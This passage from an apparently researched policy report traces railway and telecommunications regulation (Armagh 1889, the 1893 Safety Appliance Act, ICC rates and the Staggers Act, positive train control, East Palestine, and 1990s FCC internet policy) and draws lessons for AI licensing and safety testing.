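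The Board could object to poor signals on a new line, as it did at Ballynahinch, but on older lines it could only try to persuade the company.

On 12 June 1889 a crowded Sunday school excursion train stalled on a steep slope near Armagh, in Ireland. The crew decided to take the front portion ahead and leave the rest behind. The carriages had a type of continuous brake that stopped working when the crew uncoupled the train, and the handbrake could not hold the rear portion. The rear carriages rolled down the hill and hit a following train. The collision killed 80 people and injured 260, and about a third of the victims were children.

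Continuous brakes that applied themselves when a train separated would probably have held the carriages. Block signalling would have kept the second train out of the section. The railway instead relied on a time interval between the two trains, which gave no protection once the first one stalled.

Parliament passed the Regulation of Railways Act on 30 August, 11 weeks after the collision. The Act let the Board order companies to adopt all three measures on passenger lines, including lines that were already open, and required continuous brakes to apply automatically if the connection between vehicles failed. Companies could issue bonds to pay for the equipment. Congress required brakes and couplers on American trains four years later.

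So Britain had inspected new lines for almost half a century before the government could require the main safety equipment on existing ones. The 1842 inspections were meant to protect passengers, not staff. Of the 276 people who died on the railways in 1858, 131 worked for the railway companies or their contractors, and 51 were passengers.

The history of British railways supports a limited version of step 1. The government reviewed each new passenger line and could keep it closed, but only from about a decade after the first intercity railway opened. Most lines open at the end of 1843 had started running before the Board had that power. Prior approval also covered only a line's condition when it opened, and gave the Board little control over how companies maintained their lines and ran their trains afterwards.

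## Couplers and brakes on American railroads: the Safety Appliance Act of 1893

American railroads opened without any federal safety inspection. The federal government first subsidised them, then regulated their rates and service, and turned to safety last, once the industry was mature, according to the American Historical Association's *Historical Perspectives on Transportation Safety Regulations* (2024), a briefing for congressional staff. *Adams and the Sunshine Commission*, a chapter of Thomas McCraw's *Prophets of Regulation*, reports that companies laid nearly 30,000 miles of new track in the five years after 1868. The network had exceeded 150,000 miles by March 1893, when Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act. Until then, safety was mostly a matter for the states and the companies.

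### State commissions and the Revere collision

Some states set up railroad commissions as early as the 1840s. According to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, most were meant to improve safety but had few powers and little influence.

The Massachusetts Board of Railroad Commissioners, founded in 1869, had the best reputation. According to Crafts's *State Railroad Commissions*, its three members had to investigate every fatal accident and examine the track, bridges and stations of every railroad in the state each year. They could report a company that kept breaking the law to the attorney general. If a company was running trains dangerously but legally, they could only recommend changes and publish their reasons. Charles Francis Adams Jr., who directed most of the board's work in its first decade, wrote that the commissioners had "no power, except to recommend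 and report", as quoted in American Heritage's *Men Who Made the Rules* (2026). Adams relied on public opinion to get companies to follow the recommendations, and the companies knew that the legislature could turn a rejected recommendation into law.

On the evening of 26 August 1871, a broken-down locomotive delayed a train on a single-track branch of the Eastern Railroad, north of Boston. Company rules required outbound branch trains to wait for it at the junction, where they blocked the main line. A telegram could have cleared the queue, but the superintendent did not trust the telegraph for directing trains. When the line opened, a slow local train set off with the Portland express close behind it. The driver of the express did not know the local was ahead, and he was about 800 feet away when he saw its dim tail lamps at Revere station. His train had only hand brakes, which slowed it from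 25 or 30 miles an hour to about 10 before it hit the local. The board counted 29 deaths. Other counts run as high as 32, according to Blanchard (2023), in *1871 — Aug 26, Trains Collide, Eastern RR of Mass., Revere Station*.

The board held an inquiry and urged the state's railroads to adopt the telegraph, block signalling, stronger carriages and air brakes. Managers doubted many of these ideas at first, but Crafts thinks the railroads adopted them earlier because of the board's constant pressure. Only one Massachusetts railroad used George Westinghouse's air brake at the time of the Revere collision, but by 1877 most of the state's passenger trains had it. In the seven years after the collision, Massachusetts railroads carried about 230 million passengers, and only two died from causes beyond their control. Another fatal accident ended that run in 1878.

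The board could compel almost nothing, but it got much of what it asked for, partly because of the threat of liability. The collision cost the Eastern about half a million dollars in damages, according to American Heritage's *The Great Rail Wreck At Revere* (2026), which comes to roughly $5,800 for each person killed or injured. Crafts writes that the collision made managers aware of the risk of such payments.

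Railroad workers had much less power to make companies pay. Courts usually rejected a claim if the employer could show that the worker had accepted the risks of the job or was partly at fault, or that a fellow employee had caused the accident. Surveys from about 1900 found that only about half of families recovered anything after a worker's death, and they received about half a year's pay on average. Aldrich estimates that a worker's death cost a railroad perhaps $200.

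### Links, pins and hand brakes

Freight trains were especially dangerous for the people who worked on them. Most freight cars had a drawbar with a socket at each end. To couple two cars, a brakeman stood between them as one rolled towards the other, guided an iron link into the socket, and dropped a pin through the link. If he was slow, or the two drawbars were at different heights, the cars could crush his hand or his body. To uncouple the cars, he had to go between them again and pull out the pin.

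Each car also had a hand brake, usually worked by a wheel at roof level. When the engineer whistled for brakes, brakemen ran along the tops of the moving cars and tightened the wheels one after another. Some fell, and others hit low bridges.

According to Aldrich, 8.52 of every thousand American trainmen died at work in 1889, twice the British rate. Overhead obstructions and falls from cars killed 3.25 per thousand, and coupling killed 1.73. Together these caused nearly three fifths of the deaths.

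Two inventions made most of this work unnecessary. Eli Janney patented an automatic coupler in 1873. When two cars meet, their hinged iron jaws close around each other and lock. A lever at the side of the car releases them, so nobody has to stand between the cars.

Westinghouse introduced his air brake in 1869 and soon improved it. In the improved version, a pump on the locomotive fills a pipe that runs the length of the train, along with a small tank on each car. The brakes stay off while the pressure in the pipe is high. When the engineer lets air out of the pipe, a valve on each car uses air from the car's tank to press the brakes against the wheels. If the train breaks apart, the pipe opens and the brakes come on automatically, unlike those on the train at Armagh.

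Air brakes and automatic couplers existed for about 20 years before Congress required them, as people often say, but that figure exaggerates how long the railroads ignored a ready solution. With early air brakes, the front cars of a long freight train braked before the rear ones, which then ran into them. Westinghouse didn't have a brake that worked on long freight trains until about 1887. Aldrich dates Janney's coupler to roughly the same time, well after the first patent, and says railroads began installing the new equipment after 1888.

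### Why railroads were slow to change

By 1893 only about 300,000 of the country's 1.3 million locomotives and cars had automatic couplers, according to McChord's *Prevention of Railroad Accidents* (1913). McChord was a member of the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal agency Congress created in 1887, mainly to regulate railroad rates.

The equipment was expensive to fit to so many cars, and the injuries it prevented cost the companies little. But even a company that cared about its workers had a reason to wait, because the first companies to invest got only part of the benefit until the others followed. Railroads constantly exchanged cars, so a company that fitted automatic couplers still had to join its cars to other companies' link-and-pin cars by hand. The engineer could control air brakes only as far back as the air pipe ran, so a single car without a pipe cut off every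 car behind it.

The industry needed a common standard but took a long time to find one. According to the International Labour Office's 1920s study *Automatic Couplings and the Safety of Railway Workers*, American railroad engineers had formed an association, the Master Car Builders, to study automatic couplers as early as 1867. The association settled on Janney's type only in the late 1880s and could not force companies to buy it.

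Several states passed their own coupler laws. McChord says these made matters worse because they led railroads to adopt different types of coupler in different states, even though the same cars travelled through all of them.

This partly explains why the industry came to accept a federal law. The American Historical Association briefing argues that railroads' usual opposition to regulation weakens when one federal rule and one regulator can replace up to 51 sets of rules and regulators. Outside the companies, Lorenzo Coffin, a former Iowa railroad commissioner, lobbied for the law for six years, and the ICC's secretary, Edward Moseley, campaigned for it from 1889. The ICC's first accident statistics, published in 1889 and 1890, showed how many trainmen were dying while coupling and braking cars.

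### What the Act required

Aldrich calls the Safety Appliance Act the first federal law intended mainly to improve safety at work. It applied to railroads in interstate commerce, and had three main requirements:

- By 1895, cars needed secure handholds on their ends and sides, and drawbars at a standard height.
- By January 1898, cars needed couplers that locked automatically on impact and that workers could release without going between the cars.
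- By the same date, locomotives needed power brakes, and each train needed enough cars with train brakes for the engineer to control its speed without using brakemen.

The Act required railroads to use certain equipment and described what it had to do, without naming Janney or Westinghouse, so other inventors could still compete. Congress left the drawbar height to the railroads' trade association, and the ICC was able to announce the standard a month after the Act passed.

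Other parts of the Act dealt with the railroads' reasons for delay. A railroad that had equipped its trains could refuse unequipped cars from other companies, so a company that fell behind risked losing business. Each violation carried a $100 penalty. If an illegally equipped car hurt a worker, the company could no longer argue that he had accepted the risk by staying in his job.

The ICC twice extended the railroads' deadline for brakes and couplers, and the Act did not take full effect until 1 August 1900, more than seven years after it passed. Coupling accidents killed 433 workers in 1893 alone, so the delay probably led to many deaths, though fitting a million vehicles in much less time would have been difficult.

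### Enforcement and *Johnson v. Southern Pacific*

The ICC appointed its first equipment inspector in 1899. By 1913 it had 31, or about one for every 77,000 locomotives and cars. So few inspectors could have some effect because their work was simple. They could walk along a train and see whether a coupler was missing or broken, and didn't have to predict how a new machine would behave. Inspectors found defects in about 312 of every 1,000 cars they examined in 1904, and in about 45 of every 1,000 by 1911.

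The Act required train brakes on a "sufficient" number of cars, which was too vague to enforce because companies could argue about what was sufficient. In 1903 Congress set the minimum at half the cars in each train and let the ICC raise it. The minimum reached 85 per cent in 1910.

The courts also had to decide what counted as an automatic coupler. On 5 August 1900, four days after the Act took full effect, a brakeman named Johnson, working on a Southern Pacific train at Promontory, Utah, was ordered to couple the locomotive to a dining car. The locomotive had a Janney coupler and the dining car had a Miller hook. Each could couple automatically with its own kind, but not with the other. Johnson went between the locomotive and the car to connect them, and lost his hand when the equipment crushed it.

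Johnson sued, and two lower courts ruled for the company. In December 1904 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed them. It held that a locomotive was a "car" under the Act, that an empty dining car waiting for its next interstate train was still in interstate use, and that couplers that could not couple automatically with each other did not satisfy the law. If the lower courts' rulings had stood, a railroad might have complied by fitting mismatched couplers that workers still had to go between the cars to operate.

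### How much the law reduced deaths

Aldrich gives death rates from before the Act, two years after it passed, and just after it took full effect. The row for other causes below is the total minus coupling and braking deaths.

| Deaths per thousand American trainmen | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coupling | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Braking (falls from cars and overhead obstructions) | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
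| Other causes | 3.54 | 2.81 | 4.54 |
| All causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |

Deaths from coupling and braking, the dangers that the Act addressed, fell by 55 per cent and 38 per cent respectively from 1889 to 1901. Deaths from other causes rose, so the total death rate fell by only 14 per cent.

The Act doesn't account for all of the improvement in coupling and braking. More than half of the fall in the coupling rate had happened by 1895, when the coupler deadline was still years away. Some companies may have started early because they knew the law was coming, but they also had commercial reasons. Aldrich notes that the new equipment raised productivity as well as safety, and McChord says that the longer and heavier trains of the following years would have been impossible without it. The country was also in the middle of a depression in 1895, and Aldrich finds that work was generally more dangerous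 in booms.

McChord's figures cover a longer period. Coupling killed 433 railroad employees in 1893 and 209 in 1911, although the number of locomotives and cars had almost doubled. Per million vehicles, deaths fell by 74 per cent and injuries by 86 per cent. McChord's agency enforced the Act and so had an interest in showing that it worked, but the declines are large and occurred in the kind of accident the equipment was designed to prevent.

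Aldrich describes the campaign for brakes and couplers as the most successful effort to improve work safety in the nineteenth century, and says that the risks to trainmen had fallen dramatically by 1900. In this account, which seems right, the law reinforced a change that companies had already begun. Railroads would probably have adopted the equipment eventually because it was profitable. But more than three quarters of their vehicles still lacked automatic couplers in 1893, and a national deadline gave each company much less reason to wait for the others.

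Coupling killed 0.94 of every thousand British trainmen in 1889 and 0.74 in 1901, a period when Britain did not require automatic couplers. The American rate had only come down to about the British level. According to the International Labour Office study, the risk in America had been exceptionally high to begin with. British inspectors thought company rules gave enough protection, and in 1908 the chairman of a British committee questioned whether the small number of coupling accidents justified the cost and disruption of a change. Most of Europe still had no automatic couplers in the mid-1920s.

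Railroad work as a whole remained very dangerous. According to Richards in *Railroad Accidents*, 3,632 of about 1.3 million American railroad employees died at work in the year to June 1904. That is about one in 357, a slightly higher rate than in 1889. More than half of the 163,171 people who died on American railroads from 1890 to 1909 were trespassers, whom better couplers could not protect. Most of them were walking on or near the tracks.

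Aldrich credits the later improvement more to laws that made accidents expensive. In 1908 Congress limited the defences that railroads could use when injured workers sued, and the cost of a worker's death rose from perhaps $200 to about $2,000. Liability gave companies a reason to find dangers other than the two that the 1893 Act had required them to fix, and large companies set up safety departments and began to look for hidden ones. Employee death rates fell steadily after 1910.

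### Boiler inspection and accident reports

Congress did not require federal inspection of locomotive boilers until 1911, 73 years after it first required steamboat inspections. The railroads did most of the routine inspections under federal supervision, and a federal inspector could order an unsafe boiler out of service. In 1915 Congress extended the law to the rest of the locomotive. Aldrich thinks that most of the railroad equipment rules passed after 1900 did some good, but that their combined effect was small because they dealt with fairly minor risks.

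Incident reporting had wider effects, but they came slowly. From 1901, interstate railroads had to report every collision and derailment, and its cause, to the ICC each month under oath. The ICC published the results in quarterly bulletins, which showed that human error caused most serious train accidents. For example, dispatchers sent wrong orders, and crews misread or forgot their orders.

In 1903 the ICC recommended that Congress make block signalling compulsory. Bills to do this came before every Congress from 1905, but none had passed by 1913, 24 years after Parliament gave the Board of Trade the power to require it in Britain. Railroads extended block signalling anyway, from about 48,700 miles of line in 1906 to 76,400 in 1911. Some of the worst collisions still happened on lines that had it, because drivers missed or ignored the signals. In 1906 Congress told the ICC to study devices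 that would stop a train automatically if its driver passed a danger signal. Underground and elevated railways already used them, but few people thought them practical for ordinary lines.

### Positive train control

Positive train control is a modern version of that idea. A computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position and speed and receives signal and speed limit information by radio. It calculates the distance the train needs to stop, warns the engineer if the train is going too fast, and applies the brakes if the engineer doesn't respond.

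The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order railroads to change, began calling for this kind of system in 1969, according to METRO Magazine. The Federal Railroad Administration, the safety regulator, issued technical standards in 2005 but did not require railroads to install anything. In September 2008, a commuter train and a freight train collided at Chatsworth, California, killing 25 people. The next month, Congress required railroads to install the system by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain very dangerous chemicals.

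Most railroads were going to miss the deadline, so in October 2015 Congress moved it to the end of 2018 and let railroads that met certain conditions take up to two more years. On 29 December 2020, two days before the extended deadline, the regulator announced that positive train control was working on all the required lines (Eno Center for Transportation, *Railroads Successfully Implement Positive Train Control Technology Two Days Before Extended Deadline*). Those lines covered 57,536 miles, according to Shepardson (2020), *Transportation Dept. Announces Railroads, Transit Systems Meet Key Safety Deadline*. The largest railroads had spent nearly $11.5 billion on the system since 2008, according to an industry association figure in ENR's *US Railroads Finally Meet Positive Train Control Install Mandate*. That is about $200,000 for each mile of the required network, not counting what smaller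 and commuter railroads spent.

A familiar cause of the delay was that trains often run on other companies' tracks, so 41 railroads needed systems that worked together. GAO, the investigative office of Congress, also found that the work affected almost every aspect of railroad operations.

### Why the 1893 mandate worked

It took Congress more than seven years to get brakes and couplers onto the whole network, and more than 12 to do the same with positive train control. In both cases officials could count the accidents they wanted to prevent. But by 1893 railroads were already using the brakes and couplers in ordinary service and could fit them car by car. Compliance was also easy to check, because an inspector could test a coupler on the spot. With positive train control, railroads had to make a complicated system work across many companies after the law had passed, and the regulator had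 to certify each company's system.

The 1893 Act doesn't support step 1, the claim that governments reviewed railroads for safety before deployment. No federal official had to approve a new American railroad, locomotive or car before it ran. After decades of deaths, Congress required proven devices on equipment already in use. This better fits Branch's version of the history, in which railroads are an example of harm that grew without early rules.

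Congress could have required handholds and a standard drawbar height decades before the 1893 act, since neither depended on a new invention. Early rules could not have solved everything, though, because in 1870 no air brake yet worked on freight trains.

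## Railroad rates, regulatory capture and the deregulation of 1980

For most of the twentieth century, federal law also controlled what American railroads could charge, whom they had to serve and where they could open or close lines. Congress repealed much of this economic regulation in 1980 but left the safety rules in force. Commentary on AI often merges the two, which is easy to do because the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) both set rates and enforced the coupler and brake law. Railroads were the first American industry whose prices a federal commission supervised. Saydlowski, in *The Folly of Rail Reregulation in the 21st Century*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Tax Reform, calls them the first under federal regulation, starting in 1887, but the federal government had inspected steamboats for safety since 1838.

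### Why a short trip could cost more than a long one

A railroad has to pay for its land and track no matter how many trains it runs, but carrying one more carload costs little, so a low price is better than no business. Railroads that served the same cities kept undercutting each other, and by the 1870s these rate wars had left them unable to cover their debts, according to Buck's Yale Law Journal note *Railroad Regulation Reinterpreted*. Companies tried to share out traffic through agreements called pools, but members cheated and courts tended to strike the agreements down. So the railroads charged more to customers who had no alternative.

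Suppose a railroad runs 300 miles from a large city to Chicago and passes a farming town 100 miles from Chicago. A rival line also connects the city with Chicago, but no other railroad serves the town. The railroad carries 100 carloads a month from each place, and its fixed costs are $4,000 a month.

| | Large city | Farming town |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to Chicago | 300 miles | 100 miles |
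| Price per carload | $25 | $45 |
| Price per mile | about 8 cents | 45 cents |
| Cost of running each carload | $20 | $10 |
| Monthly contribution to fixed costs | $500 | $3,500 |

The farmers pay almost twice as much for a third of the distance, yet the railroad only just covers its fixed costs. Suppose a law forbids it to charge more for the shorter trip. If it lowers the town's price to $25, it collects only half of what it needs. If it raises the city's price to $45, the city's shippers move to the rival line and the railroad falls $500 short.

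Saydlowski defends unequal prices today on similar grounds, arguing that if customers with alternatives leave, the remaining ones have to cover all the fixed costs. That explains why some difference in price may be necessary, but not how large it should be. In the example, the railroad could still charge the farmers $60 and keep the extra as profit.

Real railroads did much the same. The Wabash railroad charged 15 cents per hundred pounds from Peoria, Illinois, to New York, but 25 cents from Gilman, which was 86 miles closer. Large shippers also negotiated discounts called rebates, and Standard Oil used them to pressure its competitors.

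### The Grange and the Interstate Commerce Commission

Many farmers organised through the Grange, a society founded in 1867 that grew quickly in the Midwest in the early 1870s. Several states there passed "Granger laws", which capped railroad rates or banned higher charges for shorter trips. But in 1886, in a case about the Gilman and Peoria rates, the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate rates for trips that crossed state lines.

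*AI Needs a Grange* (Lehrer and de Quesada Covey, 2026) offers the Grange movement as a model for giving local communities more say over AI. But the farmers' campaign against the railroads eventually turned to the federal government, because states could not regulate most long-distance traffic.

Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887. It required railroads to publish their rates and keep them "reasonable and just", banned rebates and pools, and restricted charging more for a shorter trip than for a longer one. It also created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to enforce these rules. The Act built on an old rule of English and American law that a common carrier must serve everyone on fair terms.

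The Supreme Court weakened the commission in 1897 by ruling that it had no power to set rates. In 1906 the Hepburn Act let the commission set maximum rates and wrote the railroads' duty to provide transport "upon reasonable request" into federal law.

In 1920 Congress let the commission set minimum rates, to stop rate wars, and required railroads to get its approval before they built or abandoned a line. The commission judged whether the public needed the line, not whether it was safe. Congress gave the commission similar control over trucking companies in 1935.

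### Whom the commission served

By the 1970s many critics believed the commission protected the companies it regulated from competition. The historian Gabriel Kolko had argued in the 1960s that railroads shaped federal regulation in their favour from early on. Ralph Nader's consumer movement accused the commission of helping railroads divide up markets and raise prices.

Some of the evidence for regulatory capture is strong. A minimum rate prevents a company from winning customers by cutting its price, and the limits on new trucking firms protected existing ones. The commission also took four years to approve the Southern Railway's larger grain car, which lowered costs. Saydlowski says the commission blocked the car.

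Buck accepts that the railroads influenced the law but doubts they got what they wanted. Many lobbied against the 1887 Act, and they would have preferred a much weaker commission. They also failed to get the government to enforce their pools. The political scientist Elizabeth Sanders, whose work Buck draws on, regards the Act as a compromise between capitalists and farmers, both of whom had proposed more radical measures.

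The railroads' finances are also evidence against a simple story of capture. In the mid- to late 1970s they earned only about 2.5 per cent on their investments. The commission made them keep running branch lines at a loss, which a commission that served the railroads would hardly have done. Saydlowski describes something close to the opposite of capture, a commission that refused to ease its rate controls while rising costs pushed major railroads towards bankruptcy in 1917.

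The record fits better with a commission that protected whoever already benefited from existing arrangements, including truckers, some shippers and small towns as well as railroads. Each group could object to changes that threatened it, and the commission was slow to settle these disputes. When two railroads asked in 1963 to buy the struggling Rock Island line, the commission took ten years to produce a nonbinding proposal.

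### The Staggers Act of 1980

By the late 1970s, bankrupt companies ran more than a fifth of the country's track, and trains had to slow down on nearly a sixth of the network, often because the track was in bad repair. Saydlowski blames regulation, while Buck mainly blames trucks, which ran on government-funded roads, and both probably mattered. Savage (2003), in *Deregulation and Safety*, explains that the rules stopped railroads from negotiating prices with individual customers to compete with trucks and barges, and made them keep many rural lines open years after most of the traffic had gone.

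Congress loosened the rules in 1976 and went much further in the Staggers Rail Act of 1980:

- Railroads could sign confidential contracts with customers, and the commission had no say over the prices in them.
- For other traffic, the commission could review a rate only if the railroad faced no effective competition. Today a rate is also safe from challenge if it is below 180 per cent of the cost of serving that customer.
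- Railroads could abandon unprofitable lines much more quickly.

This was deregulation in the strict sense, but it was only partial. Railroads still have a common-carrier duty towards customers without contracts. Congress abolished the ICC at the end of 1995 and gave its remaining economic powers to the Surface Transportation Board. The board can still order a railroad to lower an unreasonable rate, but there were only 52 rate cases between 1996 and early 2022.

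For about two decades the results were good for most customers. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Impact of the Staggers Rail Act of 1980*, rates fell by 1 to 2 per cent a year after inflation, whereas they had risen by nearly 3 per cent a year just before the Act. The railroads' average return on investment rose from 2 per cent in the 1970s to about 7 per cent, and they spent $364 billion on improving and maintaining track and equipment between 1980 and 2002. In *The Success of the Staggers Rail Act of 1980*, Winston (2016) calls this a rare case in which both railroads and shippers gained, and argues that Congress should remove the remaining economic rules.

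Buck's figures for later years are less favourable. Rates rose by almost 30 per cent after inflation between 2005 and 2022. By then, mergers had reduced the number of large railroads from 40 in 1980 to a handful, and six remain. The large railroads also cut their network from almost 165,000 miles to about 91,000, though they sold many of those lines to smaller companies. Big retailers such as Walmart could negotiate better contracts than small shippers. The leader of one shipping association complained, "We're going back to 1887."

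Saydlowski says rates are still more than 40 per cent lower than before the Act. That figure comes from the railroads' trade association and measures average revenue for each ton carried one mile. The average can fall when railroads carry more coal over long distances, even if no customer pays less.

### Whether deregulation made railroads safer

Congress was adding safety rules while it removed economic ones. In 1969 tank cars ruptured in a series of accidents that were disastrous for people living near the tracks. The next year Congress gave the Federal Railroad Administration power to regulate every area of railroad safety. The agency created six classes of track, each with a maximum speed and detailed engineering standards, and hired inspectors to enforce them.

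Accidents then fell sharply. Mercatus Center's *The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety* reports that the major freight railroads had more than 11,000 accidents in 1978 and 1,867 in 2013, although rail mileage travelled had doubled. The centre, which favours markets over regulation, was summarising a study by two of its researchers, Jerry Ellig and Patrick McLaughlin. They credit the Staggers Act with about 89 per cent of the fall in the accident rate, even though the number of federal safety requirements quadrupled after 1975. In their account, profitable railroads could afford to maintain their track, and they ran more trains that carried a single commodity from origin to destination, which reduced the dangerous work of sorting cars in yards.

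The study used software to count words such as "must" and "shall" in federal rules as a measure of safety regulation. This count gives a rule about paperwork as much weight as a rule about broken rails, and it doesn't show how often inspectors visited. The weak link between the count and accidents is therefore poor evidence that inspection did little to prevent them.

Savage's figures show why the causes are so hard to separate. The rate of collisions and derailments peaked in 1978, two years before the Act. Spending on track rose considerably from 1982, and Savage has no doubt that this spending reduced accidents caused by bad track. But federal inspectors also began checking much more track after 1978, and inspections and spending rose together until the mid-1990s. Safety regulators told Congress in 1995 that deregulation had simply given railroads the money to do what the inspectors were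 asking.

Freeing prices probably made railroads safer, because companies close to bankruptcy had been neglecting their track. This supports the claim that badly designed economic rules can undermine safety. It doesn't show that railroads would have become as safe without safety rules, since Congress never removed them.

Deregulation also affected road safety. Savage cites Kenneth Boyer's estimate that deregulating both railroads and trucking moved some freight from trains to trucks, causing between 30 and 230 extra deaths a year.

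Whether railroads are still getting safer depends partly on the starting year. In *The Wrong Track*, Stout (2026) reports that train accidents fell from 4.1 per million train-miles in 2005 to 2.6 in 2025. Buck, citing a report from Public Rail Now, which argues for a public rail system, says accident rates have risen since 2013 by 52 per cent at Union Pacific, 72 per cent at CSX and 123 per cent at Norfolk Southern. Buck blames cost-cutting and says that by 2021 Norfolk Southern gave workers 84 seconds to inspect a car, a job on which inspectors had once spent about three minutes.

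### East Palestine and the Railway Safety Act

In February 2023 a wheel bearing overheated and failed on a Norfolk Southern freight train near East Palestine, Ohio. Thirty-eight cars derailed, 11 of them carrying hazardous materials, according to Progressive Railroading's *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing*. Days later, officials had toxic chemicals in five tank cars released and burned, which sent a dark cloud over the town.

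Senators introduced the Railway Safety Act the next month. It would require two-person crews on the largest railroads' freight trains, set federal standards for trackside detectors that spot overheating bearings, expand inspections, and speed up the replacement of older tank cars. The full Senate never voted on the first version. In May 2026, with President Trump's support, a House committee voted 54 to 11 to add the measure to a large transport bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026).

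Congress had still not passed the Act in late November. It had extended the existing transport law in September but still had to negotiate the long-term bill (Jeans-Gail, 2026, *Capitol Hill Passenger Rail News Roundup*). Senator Maria Cantwell, who was preparing to lead the Senate Commerce Committee again, said the Act was "absolutely" a priority (Datoc and Sivak, 2026, *Rail safety legislation within reach for Senate Democrats*).

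The Act has sponsors from both parties and the support of the rail unions. BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, calls it vital to preventing another derailment like the one in East Palestine and lists two-person crews among its priorities. Railroads and other businesses say it will cost them billions and raise consumer prices, according to FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*. Americans for Tax Reform says many such rules work more like "union jobs programs".

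Stout makes the most detailed case against the Act, writing for the International Center for Law & Economics, a policy group whose donors include companies. Stout argues that detailed mandates would lock in current technology and that railroads already have good reasons to prevent accidents. Within months of the derailment, the large railroads had installed about 1,000 more detectors and lowered the temperature that triggers an alert. Stout also cites a study for the state of Minnesota, which found that the running costs of extra detectors would exceed their safety benefits.

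But the railroads took these steps after a disaster and under the threat of legislation. The Minnesota study covered smaller railroads' track, so it shows little about main lines like the one through East Palestine. Detector standards seem better justified than the crew rule, at least as a response to this accident, because a detector can catch a failing bearing and the train already had three crew members.

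### Licences for AI developers and tests of AI models

The ICC's record is mainly a warning about regulators that control prices and entry. Because the commission could refuse a new line or a lower price, companies had a reason to use it against their competitors. An AI licensing agency could create the same incentive if it could decide how many developers the market needed or reject new ones for reasons unrelated to safety. The ICC's history gives some support to Ball's fear that established industries would use a powerful AI regulator to hold back change.

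A safety test gives the regulator less room to protect existing companies than setting rates does. A track inspector checks whether the rails are good enough for trains at a given speed, and the answer doesn't depend on who would lose business. The same could be true of an evaluation that checks whether an AI model would help someone build a biological weapon. Such a test could still keep out small developers if it were very expensive, or if large ones helped write it. The history of rate regulation offers almost no evidence on whether the test would catch dangerous models, because the officials who set freight rates were not testing for danger.

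## The internet: American light-touch policy from 1996 to 1998

Unlike the railroads in 1980, most online services in the 1990s had no special rules for Congress to repeal. Between 1996 and 1998, Congress and the Clinton administration mostly avoided adding such rules. But Congress did protect online services from many lawsuits, give telephone companies new duties, and pass laws on children's privacy and copyright.

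### Telephone rules and the first internet providers

Most Americans who went online at home in the 1990s used a modem to dial an internet service provider over a telephone line, and the provider connected them to the rest of the internet. A telephone company free to choose its customers might have refused to serve these providers, or charged them so much that only its own internet service could compete. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies as common carriers, had already made this difficult. *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet* (Oxman, 1999) describes how the agency did so.

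The FCC first opened the telephone network to other companies' equipment. AT&T, the telephone monopoly, forbade customers to attach any device it had not supplied. Thomas Carter had invented a device that linked mobile radios to telephone lines, and in 1968 the FCC ruled in his favour and struck down the ban. From 1975 customers could plug in any maker's equipment if it met the FCC's technical standards. Manufacturers had to register their devices, which was a mild form of prior approval. But the FCC checked only that a device would not harm the network, and its rules replaced AT&T's much stricter control. Oxman thinks the internet would probably not have developed without the FCC's rules, because people could not have connected their modems.

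The FCC also separated data services from the lines that carried them. In 1971 it decided not to regulate data processing as a common-carrier service, but it required telephone companies that sold data services to do so through a separate affiliate and to treat competitors equally. In 1980 it called the plain transmission of information a "basic" service and anything that added computer processing an "enhanced" one. Voicemail, for example, is an enhanced service carried over a basic phone call. The FCC later dropped the separate-affiliate requirement, but telephone companies still had to sell basic service to their competitors at published rates.

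The third decision was about price. Long-distance companies paid local telephone companies a charge for every minute of a call. In 1983 the FCC exempted enhanced service providers from this charge, so internet providers could later buy ordinary business lines and offer unlimited access for about $20 a month. If they had passed on a charge of two cents a minute, a customer who spent an hour a day online would have paid another $36 a month.

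British customers paid by the minute for local calls to their internet providers. American providers earned over $15 billion in 1998, compared with $4 billion for all of Europe, and by 1999 more than 6,000 American providers offered dial-up access. Oxman attributes part of the revenue difference to pricing. But Britain also had less competition in leased lines, which made them much more expensive, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the exemption.

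Sidak and Spulber argue in *Cyberjam* that the exemption also caused congestion on the telephone network. Local telephone companies wanted the FCC to end it, arguing that internet providers used their networks just as long-distance companies did. In effect, the FCC had favoured the internet in deciding who should pay for the network.

Oxman worked for the FCC, which had an interest in taking some credit. Outside scholars mostly agree that regulation helped, but they disagree about which rules mattered. Cannon (2003), in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries*, concludes that the rules on data services did not invent the internet but certainly contributed to its success. Blevins (2016), in *The FCC and the "Pre-Internet"*, thinks those rules get too much credit, because the FCC did not adopt them in final form until 1980, when data services were already growing.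 Blevins gives more weight to lesser-known rulings of the 1960s and 1970s that let customers attach devices, connect private networks, and share and resell lines. The threat of new competitors also pushed AT&T to improve its service.

On either account, the FCC left data services alone but heavily regulated the lines that carried them. Blevins therefore credits the open internet to years of aggressive enforcement against telephone companies, not to "light touch" restraint. In *The Federal Computer Commission*, Werbach likewise rejects the idea that the computer industry thrives without regulation, and points out that FCC rules affect every personal computer ever made.

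### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

Congress added to the telephone companies' duties in February 1996. The Telecommunications Act was meant to bring competition to local telephone service, and the text in the U.S. Code's *Interconnection* (2011) required established local companies to help their own rivals. They had to:

- connect competitors' networks to their own, with the same quality they gave themselves;
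- rent out separate parts of their networks at fair rates;
- sell their services at wholesale prices to companies that would resell them;
- give competitors space for equipment in their buildings.

The Act also kept the existing rules that gave internet providers and other information services equal access to telephone networks. Congress gave the FCC six months to write the detailed regulations. Two years later, Simon (1998) complained in *Present at the Creation* that the Act had so far produced mainly court cases and mergers. Simon, a retired IBM executive, was not a neutral judge, because he wanted Congress to free the internet from telephone regulation. Still, the Act was only partly deregulatory, since it required companies to rent their equipment to competitors.

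The FCC treated cable companies differently, with a light touch in the ordinary sense. In early 1999, when they were starting to sell fast internet access, it chose not to regulate that service for the time being.

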